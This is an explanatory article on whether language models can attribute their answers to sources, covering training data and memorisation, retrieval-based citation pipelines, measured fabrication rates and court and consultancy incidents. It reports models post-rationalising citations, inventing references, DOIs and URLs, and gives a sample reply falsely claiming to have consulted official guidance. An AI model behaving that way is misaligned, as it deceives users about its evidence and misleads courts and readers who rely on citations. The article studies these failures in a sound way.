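# Can language models cite their sources? Attribution, training data and public trust

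## What it means for an answer to have a source

A large language model is a program that generates text one word at a time, after training on a large body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them questions they once took to a search engine or a government office. Assistants answer in finished prose rather than with a list of pages, and a reader may want to know where an answer came from. The provenance of a piece of information is the record of where it came from and how it reached the reader. Attribution means linking a statement to the documents behind it, and a citation is the pointer the reader sees, such as a link, a page title or a quoted passage.

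A document can be the source of a model's answer in several senses. It may confirm the answer, the model may have drawn on it while writing, or the model may have learned the fact from it months earlier in training. Researchers test these relations with different methods, and an answer can have one without the others.

### Weights and prompts

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's completions are close to random. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct word a little more likely. After training on a great deal of text, the model gives "right", "around" and "back" a high probability and most other words a low one. A web page about passports changes the same weights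 as every other page, and nothing in the process records which page caused which change. Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, contrast this with a search engine, which, unlike a language model, keeps an index it can use to find each page again.

The weights are also far too small to hold the pages themselves. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) cite a model with 8 billion weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which take up about 7 terabytes. To measure how much a model can memorise, they trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure holds for an 8-billion-weight model, which is larger than any they trained, the model can memorise some 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens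 of its training text. The imbalance persists in current models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a fully open family of models, gives roughly 4 trillion tokens for the further training of the 8-billion-weight version, in addition to those used to train the original version.

OpenAI goes further and writes that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". This is too strong as a general claim. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court held that song lyrics memorised in a model count as a reproduction under copyright law. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, writes that the court was convinced the lyrics were "reproducibly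 contained" in the models, and lists the case as pending at the higher court. So models do retain some passages well enough to recite them. But a model that can recite a song still carries no label for the website or songbook the words came from, so memorisation is of limited help with provenance.

Sources are easier to track for text in the prompt, which is everything the model receives when it answers: the user's question, the operator's instructions and any documents added by the assistant's software. When the software adds a government web page, it has the page's title, address and date, and it can number the page so that the model can refer to it. Most assistants that cite sources work this way, using a search step to find the documents first (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Research has also focused on external documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder,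 Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers and counted 126 approaches that draw on such documents, compared with 25 that deal with what a model holds in its weights.

A model given a document in its prompt can still draw on what it learned in training. If it receives a page about passports and answers "ten years", those words could have come from the page or from its training.

### Support, use and origin

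A document *supports* a claim when someone who reads the document would agree that it contains the claim. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this corroborative attribution and describe stricter and looser standards for it. The strictest requires the answer's exact words to appear in the source. A looser one accepts a paraphrase, and another requires only that the answer follow logically from the source. Support depends only on the two texts, so the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model or a person had written it.

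A model *used* a document when its answer would have been different without that document. This is a fact about one model on one occasion, and the finished text may show no trace of it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that names Berlin. The model may take the answer from the document and cite it. Or it may produce "Berlin" from its weights and then cite the document because it agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way.

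A document is an *origin* of an answer when the model learned the recalled information from it during training. Akyurek, Bolukbasi and colleagues named the search for such documents fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. The test is again whether the answer would have been different without the document, but here that means retraining the whole model. It also requires deciding what counts as a different answer. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the retrained model answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", the missing document contributed to the content of the original answer, but if it answered "3,475,000 metres", the document did not, because only the wording changed. Nobody retrains a large model to check one sentence, so researchers estimate the influence of training documents with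 methods that need less computation.

Papers use "attribution" for all of these relations. Even "contributive attribution" has two meanings. In Worledge and colleagues' paper it means origin, but in *ContextCite* (2024), which proposes a method for tracing a statement to parts of the text that the model received, it means use of the prompt. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if it meets the requirements for both support and use. Anyone who reads that a product offers attribution therefore has to find out which kind.

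In ordinary cases, one of these relations can hold without the others. Suppose someone asks a model how long a passport is valid, without attaching any documents, and the model answers "ten years" from its weights. The assistant's software then searches the British government's website, GOV.UK, and adds a link to *Getting your first adult passport*, which contains the sentence "An adult passport is valid for 10 years." The page supports the answer, but the model did not use it, because it was never in the prompt. If the page went online after training ended, it is not an origin of the answer either.

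When a model uses a source that doesn't support its answer, it has usually misread the source. Official guidance on spotting forged passports, *Basic passport checks (accessible)*, gives the validity of several older designs as "normally 10 years up to a maximum of 10 years 9 months". According to a note below, adult passports issued from 10 September 2018 last ten years. A model that uses the range but misses the note will tell someone applying today that their passport will last ten years and nine months. Without the page, it would probably have answered correctly. A search for sources that support the wrong answer finds none, but a method like the one in *ContextCite* should identify the line the model misread.

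Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) give examples of origin without support in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They ranked the training passages of an 8-billion-weight model by estimated influence on particular answers. One question asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The top passage for the answer "Dutch" said he was born in Amsterdam but did not mention his language. When the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra that mentioned neither Munich nor Germany. The rankings are estimates, and Chang and colleagues judge a few of them to be noise, but a model can evidently arrive at a fact from passages that never state it.

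Models cite documents that support an answer but weren't used to produce it often enough to matter in practice. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were post-rationalised in this way. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations were unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia content. To look for an explanation, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Whether it added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and this matching could happen alongside answer generation without depending on it.

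### A claim with thousands of sources

Many sources support the sentence "A UK adult passport is valid for ten years", including GOV.UK, newspapers, travel sites and forums. A local paper, the Gazette, printed it in 2023 in an article for holidaymakers. But a source can also support a false claim. Smartphone iD's *What are the Passport Expiration Rules in the UK?*, a page from a company that sells a passport-photo app, gives ten years for child passports as well, when the official figure is five. An assistant that repeated this and cited the page would be wrong, even though its source supported the claim.

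Even the true sentence has exceptions. Passports issued shortly before the change in September 2018 can run until 2029, nine months beyond the usual ten years. The consumer organisation Which? warns that travellers cannot enter the EU on a passport issued more than ten years ago, so the extra nine months don't help someone flying to Spain. HM Passport Office also issues some passports for shorter periods, under staff guidance called *Restricted validity passports* (2012). A page can support the general sentence even when the person asking needs one of the exceptions.

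Use is hard to establish for a fact this common. Without the GOV.UK page in the prompt, the model would almost certainly still answer "ten years", so by the definition above it did not use the page. Two pages in the same prompt can also mask each other's effect. If both contain the answer, the model can still get it from one when the other is removed, so a test that removes one document at a time will show no effect for either.

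Origin is harder to identify, because probably no single page taught the model the passport sentence. If developers deleted any one of the thousands of pages and retrained the model, the answer would stay the same, even though the pages together are the reason the model gives the right number. Worledge and colleagues raise the general worry that, at the scale of modern training data, a single source may have no noticeable effect on the output.

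Other facts are rarely written down. According to the forgery guidance, the stitching thread in passports introduced in 1988 is white and should not fluoresce under ultraviolet light. Suppose this is the only page on the web with that detail. Support then depends on finding that page. Use is easy to test, because a model without the page will often have no other basis for an answer. If the model learned the fact in training, it learned it from this page or a copy, so the origin is as clear as it can be.

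The model may not have learned the fact, however. For rarer facts, Chang and colleagues found that influential passages more often matched only part of a name, which they think may reflect guessing from loose associations. A guess about whether a thread fluoresces has a fair chance of being right, because there are only two possible answers. If the model guessed, it didn't learn the fact from any document, and a search for the fact's origin will turn up something irrelevant.

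### What readers want provenance for

Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, observes that scholars cite to let readers check a claim, to give credit and to trace where information came from, while work on language models has dealt almost entirely with checking. Someone who asks an assistant about government rules may have other purposes too, and these purposes require different things of a citation.

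To check an answer, a reader needs a source that supports it and that she has reason to trust. One good page is enough. If she opens the page and reads the supporting sentence herself, it doesn't matter whether the model used it, but it matters more if she never opens the page and takes the link as a sign that the model consulted something.

Noticing that a rule has changed requires support from a current page. The 2018 change to passports is a good test because it began without an announcement. Mason (2018), in *Revealed*, a report for the consumer site MoneySavingExpert, found that people renewing were getting up to nine months' less validity than before. The government first declined to comment, then confirmed the change days later. Almost everything written about renewals up to that week described the old rule, so a model trained on it would have learned the old rule. For whoever runs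 an assistant, whether the model used the page matters more here than whether the page supports the answer. If answers depend on the page in the prompt, correcting the page corrects the answers. If the model answers from its weights and the link has no effect on the answer, an editor can update the page and the assistant will still give the old rule beside a link to the new one.

*Contesting a decision* requires both support and use. If a caseworker relying on an assistant wrongly tells an applicant that her passport has expired, the applicant needs the rule in force to show that the decision was mistaken. She also needs to know what the assistant's answer was based on, because rebutting a page that the software attached afterwards does not challenge the actual basis for the decision. Worledge and colleagues also call for consistency, so that when people document a decision by pointing to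 a model's output, someone who repeats the query later gets the same sources.

*Crediting an author* requires establishing use when the author's text was in the prompt, and origin when the model learned from it in training. The second case is much harder. Some authors expect royalties, as the songwriters in the Munich case did, and a scheme to pay them would have to find every major contributor. Worledge and colleagues warn that omitting one could have legal consequences. Silvello describes training data as "lost to citation" because existing methods are expensive and approximate, and produce nothing resembling a scholarly reference. He thinks the problem can realistically be tackled only for open models with documented training data.

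*Finding who is responsible* for a bad answer can involve any of the three. If the model repeated an error from a page in the prompt, the page's publisher has something to correct. If the page was sound and the model misread it, whoever built or deployed the assistant is at fault. If the error came from training, tracing it requires finding the training documents that influenced the answer, then checking which of them contain the error. Worledge and colleagues insist on that check because influential documents can be unrelated in meaning to the output, and deleting unrelated ones may not fix the error.

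*Position: The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models* proposes that in factual settings, an assistant should make a claim only if it can identify a source that entails it, and should otherwise decline to answer. The paper argues that a model's weights are not a reliable record of where a fact came from, and that this problem grows as models train on text written by other models. The rule would help anyone who wants to check an answer, but it requires only that a source support the claim, not that the assistant got the claim from that source. An assistant could comply by answering from its weights and then finding a page that agrees, which would not help an author who wants credit or an editor who needs later corrections to reach the public.

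## When a model gives references from memory

An assistant without a search step can list references at the end of an answer. The model writes the list one word at a time, like the rest of the answer, and some of the works may not exist. Researchers call these fabricated references. A model can also name a real work but get its authors, year or identifier wrong.

### How a model invents a reference

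Suppose a psychologist asks a language model without a search tool for a paper on online treatment of body dysmorphic disorder, a condition in which people fixate on supposed flaws in their appearance. The model starts with an author. Its training text contained many reference lists, so it gives surnames common in this field a high probability, and the software picks one. That surname makes some co-authors more likely than others. The model then produces a year and a title, which will probably combine the name of the disorder with a phrase such as "internet-based therapy" and end in "a randomised controlled trial". It adds a journal, a volume, page numbers and a DOI, the code that publishers give a paper as its permanent address. The model generates each part to fit the parts before it, without looking the paper up.

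References are everywhere in training text, so models learn their form well. The details of a particular reference may have appeared there a few times, once or never. A famous paper is cited so often that the most likely next word is usually the correct one. For an obscure paper, the most likely next word is whatever is typical of the field, and a series of typical details can describe a paper that doesn't exist. The chance of an error also grows with the number of details. If a reference has eight details and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole reference will be right only 43% of the time.

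The errors researchers have measured fit this account. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models passages from biomedical papers with one reference missing and asked them to supply it. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had made up the rest. A paper's topic greatly narrows the choice of journals, but a model can rarely name the fourth author unless it remembers the paper itself.

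Models also fabricate references less often on familiar subjects. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. The model fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

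In a test by Topaz and colleagues, the models mostly made up new references instead of copying false ones already in print. The researchers could check for copying because 50 of their 69 passages had contained a known fabricated reference when published. The models' fabricated references looked little like the printed ones, and their identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons why a model guesses instead of saying it doesn't know, one for each stage of training. Learning to predict the next word favours plausible text, and later training on human feedback penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident replies. OpenAI also says that most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. If a right answer earns one mark and anything else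 earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost three marks and "I don't know" still earned zero, guessing would raise the average score only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about paintings and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented works and to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure work leaves enough of a trace in the weights to prompt a guess. If so, asking a model for references to minor official guidance is risky, because it may have seen the guidance a few times without learning its title or date.

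### How often it happens

Linardon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. When Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o in June 2025, they found no obvious progress. Of its 176 references, 35 (20%) matched no real work, and another 64 were real but contained errors. They write in their summary that nearly two-thirds were fabricated or inaccurate, but these counts come to 56%. A working link is poor evidence that a reference is genuine, since 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references led to real articles on other topics.

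Rates for newer models vary widely. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three chatbots in March 2026 with browsing off. It asked each for 100 references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes and told them not to fabricate any. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models without web search in April and July 2026. Fan and colleagues ran the same research questions with search off and on, and they also counted real works with wrong details as failures.

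| Model | Failed references without search | With search | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% (declined 52% of requests) | not tested | Topaz and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | not tested | Topaz and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | not tested | Seifi and Seyfi |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | not tested | Seifi and Seyfi |
| Grok-4 | 50% | not tested | Seifi and Seyfi |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28% | 6% | Fan and colleagues |
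| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 7% | Fan and colleagues |

Claude Opus 4.8 had a low fabrication rate largely because it often declined to give a reference. Of the references it did give, 21% were fabricated, a higher rate than for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Across the five models in that test released in 2026, 35% of responses were fabricated and 32% were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of all 26 models, with 55% of its responses fully correct. The task may be harder than an ordinary request, since many of the passages had no genuine reference to find. The newest model in the test came out in May 2026, so later models could do better.

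The measured rate of fabrication depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references in Seifi and Seyfi's test. *GhostCite* (2026) reports 14% for a DeepSeek model, and Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, reports 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The tests probably didn't all use the same version, and their subjects and matching rules differed. Naser's software counted any reference without a close match in three databases as fabricated, but a check of 75 of those found that eight were real. A single percentage for "AI" is therefore of little use for predicting what a particular assistant will do.

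Naser also found that all ten models did worse when asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones, as one would expect if recall depends on repetition in training text. When he asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, and he concludes that prompts cause the problem. That conclusion is too broad, because models also give references unasked. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave research-level mathematics problems to eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. References appeared in 87% of the 720 pieces of reasoning they examined, and an AI agent with web search judged 17.6% of the 19,864 mentions to be fake.

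The newer models in that study referred to sources far more often than their predecessors. DeepSeek's R1 mentioned about five sources per problem, 0.5 of them fake, and its successor V4-Pro mentioned about 58, 11.6 of them fake. Across all the models, the share of mentions that were fake hardly changed between generations, but the newer models' work contained about five times as many fake mentions.

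Search usually helps a great deal, as Fan and colleagues found. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports no fabricated references when cardiologists asked for up to ten papers. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 made up ten references, 17% of the total, all after the eleventh entry. The exception is *GhostCite*, which found no consistent effect from online search across 13 models. This may be because a model with a search tool can still write some references from memory.

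Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected links from ten systems, most of them search-enabled models from 2024 and 2025, and looked up every dead link in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. They counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy from any date. By that measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their links, depending on the system, although the count will include some real pages that the archive missed. For four OpenAI models, every dead link was missing from the archive. A system that only copied addresses from its search results should produce some dead links to pages that once existed, so Rao and colleagues suspect that these models were composing addresses themselves.

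Dead links are among the easier faults to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their answers before finishing. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16% to 0.6%. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program also cannot check whether a live page is relevant to the claim beside it.

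### Courts and consultancies

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that by November 2026 courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. The count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

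The database tracks legal decisions, as Robert (2026) explains in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, so it would not include a false citation that nobody noticed or that a lawyer quietly withdrew. A British count by the barrister Matthew Lee is looser and includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. It reached 100 in October 2026, as Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

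Public bodies have made the same mistake. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor acting for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a post on an Irish politics blog, quotes a passage in which the newspaper said it understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Many people would assume that an answer from a search engine came from a real page.

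AI search may also have produced the false citations in a report on AI in business that the consultancy KPMG published in October 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, examined the report in June 2026. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* says that only five of the 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources and the other 40 had fake titles. The report also contained false case studies about the bank UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, all of which disputed the claims. GPTZero has an interest in finding such errors, but the *Financial Times* verified these, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. The same article describes the citations as mostly loose paraphrases and suggests that careless use of AI search was the cause. If so, some of the 40 may be distorted references to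 real pages. According to a headline listed by the AI Incident Database, KPMG dropped the report.

Other large firms have had similar trouble. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* reports that Deloitte submitted amended versions of two reports, and that EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found problems with up to 60% of the report's references. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that GPTZero flagged fake footnotes in four PwC Middle East reports.

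GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, worries about what he calls "secondary hallucinations", in which people and AI systems repeat false claims from reports that carry a trusted name. Topaz and colleagues' test is mildly reassuring because models without search hardly ever reproduced the fabrications already in the medical literature. That result doesn't apply to an assistant that searches the web, which could find such a report and cite it as a real page.

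### Training a model to name its sources

Ordinary training text is seldom labeled with its source. In source-aware training, developers insert an identifier into each document so that the model learns to predict the identifier from the content. They then train the model on questions whose answers end with the right identifier. If asked about passports, the model would give the answer followed by the identifier for a page. Software could check that identifier against a list of real documents, which would catch invented identifiers but not real ones attached to the wrong answer.

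A model also has to memorize a paper's identifier, which can be hard. Many biomedical papers have a PubMed number that appears alongside the title all over the web, yet 12% of the responses that Topaz and colleagues collected named a real paper without a working identifier. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Deliberately training a model on these pairings should work better, because it repeats each one more often than the web does, but it also uses up memory.

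By the earlier estimate, an 8-billion-weight model can memorise about 29 billion bits. If the documents in its 15 trillion tokens of training text average 1,000 tokens, there are 15 billion of them. A distinct label for each takes about 34 bits, or 510 billion bits in all, so the model could not hold the labels even if it memorised nothing else. Titles would take less room than random codes, because a model can partly predict a title from the text, but the gap is large. Labels for a collection of 100,000 official pages would take only 17 bits each, or under two million bits in all. The method therefore looks more practical for a small, chosen collection than for all of a model's training text. But a search index can also handle a collection of that size, and it doesn't need retraining when a page changes.

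Even a correct identifier would not show where the model learned the fact, because the training examples would reward the model for naming any page that supports the answer.

A more modest aim is to train models to stop inventing sources. Son and colleagues wanted to use one model's attempts at mathematics problems to train others, but found that many attempts relied on papers that did not exist. They wrote a prompt telling the model to work on the problem itself and to mark any step it couldn't resolve. The prompt reduced the share of responses containing a fabricated citation from 38% to 7%. They then used keyword lists to screen the attempts for citations and unsupported claims before training on them. Models can evidently also learn to decline to give references, but only two of the 26 that Topaz and colleagues tested did so at all often. Both were made by Anthropic, and both responded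 that they could not supply reliable bibliographic details.

### "Where did you learn that?"

When people ask an assistant where it learned something, a model without search has no record to consult. It can produce a fluent answer, but it generates that answer the same way it generates a reference from memory. At most, it can offer an inference. If it recites a long, distinctive passage word for word, some copy of that passage was almost certainly in its training data, and it may say so. For a common fact, such as how long a passport is valid, it can say only that it learned the fact in training.

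OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how the companies want their models to behave, and both call for honesty and openness about uncertainty. A model following them should not name a particular document as the origin of an answer when it can't tell where the answer came from, but it can still suggest where a reader could check.

If a model says from memory that an adult passport lasts ten years and is then asked for its source, a truthful reply would be: "I can't tell which documents I learned that from. GOV.UK should have the current rule, but I haven't checked it for this answer." An untruthful reply would be: "I learned that from HM Passport Office's guidance, which I consulted before answering." The second half of that reply is false. The first half could happen to be true, since the guidance may well have been in the training data, but the model has no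 grounds for saying so. Training on people's ratings could favour the untruthful reply because it is more reassuring. If the model later searches and finds the guidance, it can truthfully say that the guidance confirms the answer, but not that the answer came from it.

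## How an assistant retrieves documents and cites them

When an assistant looks up documents before answering, its software keeps a list of the pages the model received. Turning that list into good citations takes several more steps, and an answer can be fluent and have a working link even if one of those steps went wrong. A tutorial by the AI company Cohere describes the usual order: form a search query, retrieve documents, re-rank them, then write the answer with citations.

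### From a question to a linked answer

If a government department wants an assistant to answer from its own guidance, the assistant's software first cuts every page into chunks, short sections that it stores and retrieves as units. A long chunk buries the relevant sentence among others, and a short one can omit the sentence's context. For example, if a cut separates the forgery guidance's range of up to ten years and nine months from its note on newer passports, the model may receive only the range. Its answer will then be wrong, but the citation will lead to an official page that contains the range. To find the fault, a developer has to read the chunk the model received.

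Chunks also limit how precisely an assistant can cite. In a review by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of the studies cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs and only 12% cited single sentences.

Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training has taught it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The software converts the question in the same way and finds the nearest chunks, usually by cosine similarity:

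similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with two numbers per vector, a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a chunk at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.8 to a chunk at (1, 0). The software therefore ranks the first chunk higher.

A chunk can be close in meaning to the user's question and still answer a different one. "Adult passports last ten years" and "Child passports last five years" differ by only two words, so their vectors are probably close together. A parent asking about a child's passport may then get the answer for adults, with a citation that supports it. Vectors can also fail to distinguish exact strings such as form numbers, so many systems run a keyword search as well.

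Whether a keyword method or a vector method finds more of the right documents depends on the type of question. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested how well each picked out supporting documents from sets of about 20, given both the question and the correct answer. On yes-or-no questions, the keyword method found 68% of the right documents and the vector method found all of them. On questions about invented news stories, the keyword method found 71% and the vector method 68%. Both would probably do worse on a real collection, which has far more than 20 documents.

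The software then passes the nearest chunks, perhaps 50 of them, to a re-ranker, a model that reads the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing vectors prepared in advance, so developers use it only on a shortlist. A re-ranker can move the page on child passports above the page on adult ones, but it can't recover a page that the search missed. It may also score an outdated page as highly as its replacement, because both are relevant. When an answer is wrong, the developer can check the logs to see whether the search failed to put the right chunk on the shortlist or the re-ranker ranked it too low to reach the prompt.

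The software puts the best chunks into the prompt with the question. As Schreieder and colleagues point out, standard RAG doesn't produce citations by itself, so developers have to add a way for the model to refer to its documents. The database company MariaDB describes one method in *Citations*. Each chunk gets a label such as "Source 1", and the model writes a marker when it uses a chunk. A program then checks that every marker matches a real source.

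That check doesn't catch every numbering mistake. Anthropic's citation tool numbers documents across the whole conversation, starting from zero. If a developer's software looks up a number only among the newest documents, the citation can link to a page unrelated to the sentence beside it.

While writing, the model can omit a marker, put it after the wrong sentence or add a claim from its weights. The software then replaces each marker with the title and address it stored for that chunk. The address is real because the model didn't write it. But the page may have changed since the software copied it, so a reader who follows the link may not find the passage.

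### Three ways to attach citations

A model can write its citations along with the answer, choose its evidence before writing, or leave the citations to a separate step afterwards.

Citing while writing needs only one call to the model, so it is the simplest and usually the fastest method. Its typical fault is citing only part of the evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. To check the answer, a reader needs both the document that says Kinshasa is the capital and the one that reports a coup there on 28 March 2004.

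One study tested 18 models on questions that needed only one document and on questions that depended on a chain of two to four facts. It also scored citations separately for the questions that each model answered correctly. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 cited it every time. When the answer depended on a chain of facts, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary documents, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%. Most models tended to cite the document that contained the answer and omit the ones needed to reach it. Government rules often have this structure, with the rule on one page and the definition of a key term on another.

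*Choosing the evidence first* means that the model selects passages and is then instructed to write only from those. This takes several calls, so it costs more and keeps the user waiting longer. But it's known which passages each sentence started from, and a developer can inspect the selection before the model writes anything. The main risk is a bad selection. If the model picks the passport range and leaves out the note, the answer will follow its evidence closely and still be wrong. The model can also add things from its weights, even when instructed not to.

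*Finding sources afterwards* works even with a model that can't cite. The software takes each claim in the finished answer and searches for a document that supports it. An ordinary search needs little computing power, while using a language model to compare claims and documents is slow and needs much more. As in the earlier passport example, the link may lead to a page that the model never saw. If a claim is false, the software may attach the closest page it finds, or a page that repeats the mistake.

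Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. They recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses. In one question-answering test, the most advanced method for citing afterwards covered 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for the most advanced method for citing while writing. Human judges found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers cited afterwards and 69% of answers cited during writing.

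Their results on a fact-checking test are harder to interpret. Citing while writing scored 94% for correctness, which combines precision and recall, so recall must have been at least 89%. Yet coverage, which they define almost identically to recall, was only 27%. They also report that the advanced version of this method was slow, although Buchmann and Gurevych call the basic version fast. The advanced version adds reasoning and evidence-checking steps, so the number of steps probably affects speed more than when the citations are added does.

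The clearest finding is that retrieval matters more than whether the model cites sources while writing the answer or afterwards. On the fact-checking test, giving the model retrieved documents raised the correctness of citations written with the answer from about 27% to 77%. The recommendation to cite afterwards is based only on whether the sources support the answer, not on whether the model used them to write it.

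The guide *How to get a RAG application to add citations*, from the software toolkit LangChain, gives nearly the opposite advice. It suggests starting with a model that returns document identifiers in a structured form, and lists adding citations to a finished answer last. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes two modes. By default, the model finishes the answer and then adds citations, which takes slightly longer but places them more precisely. In "fast" mode, the model adds citations as it writes. Cohere says they appear at the moment the model uses a document, but a marker alone can't establish that.

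Developers can also combine methods. Buchmann and Gurevych supplemented the model's own citations with search scores and with the model's attention values, which indicate how strongly it drew on each part of the prompt while writing. This improved citation scores by at least 5% on average for each of the six models they tried.

### Tools that return the cited passage

Some companies now handle much of the citation process for developers. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a tool that splits documents into sentences before Claude reads them. Claude includes short codes in its answer for the sentences it cites. Software converts each code into a document number and a position, and copies the passage from the stored document. The developer receives the claim and the passage together, with page numbers if the document is a PDF.

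In a May 2026 version of the same documentation, Anthropic says citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The guarantee is plausible because the model never writes the quotation or the address, so it can pick the wrong sentence but can't make one up. The software developer Simon Willison calls copied quotations a form of fact-checking, since users can confirm that the words came from the documents, and considers them fairly robust protection against invented details.

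They don't protect against misreading. If Claude misses the note in the passport guidance, the tool will accurately copy the line about ten years and nine months and attach it to a wrong answer. The quotation will agree with the answer, so a reader would have to open the document and read past the quoted line to discover the error.

The tool has other gaps that matter for official documents. Claude can't cite scanned PDFs that have no extractable text. Developers can supply a page's title and other details, such as its date, in separate fields that Claude reads but can't cite. If an answer relies on the date in such a field, Claude can't cite a passage to support it. When developers ask Claude to extract several facts, Anthropic tells them to check that each has a citation, because the tool doesn't guarantee one.

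Google's equivalent for Gemini, *Grounding with Google Search*, marks a stretch of the answer and gives the address of a web page, but not the passage on that page. Google's sample code uses the label "cited text" for words from Gemini's answer, while Anthropic uses it for words from the source. A developer who confused the two could show readers the model's own sentence as a quotation from the page.

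### Training models to cite well

Developers can also train a model to cite better through reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research assistants, gives this formula for the citation part of the score:

reward = 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × format

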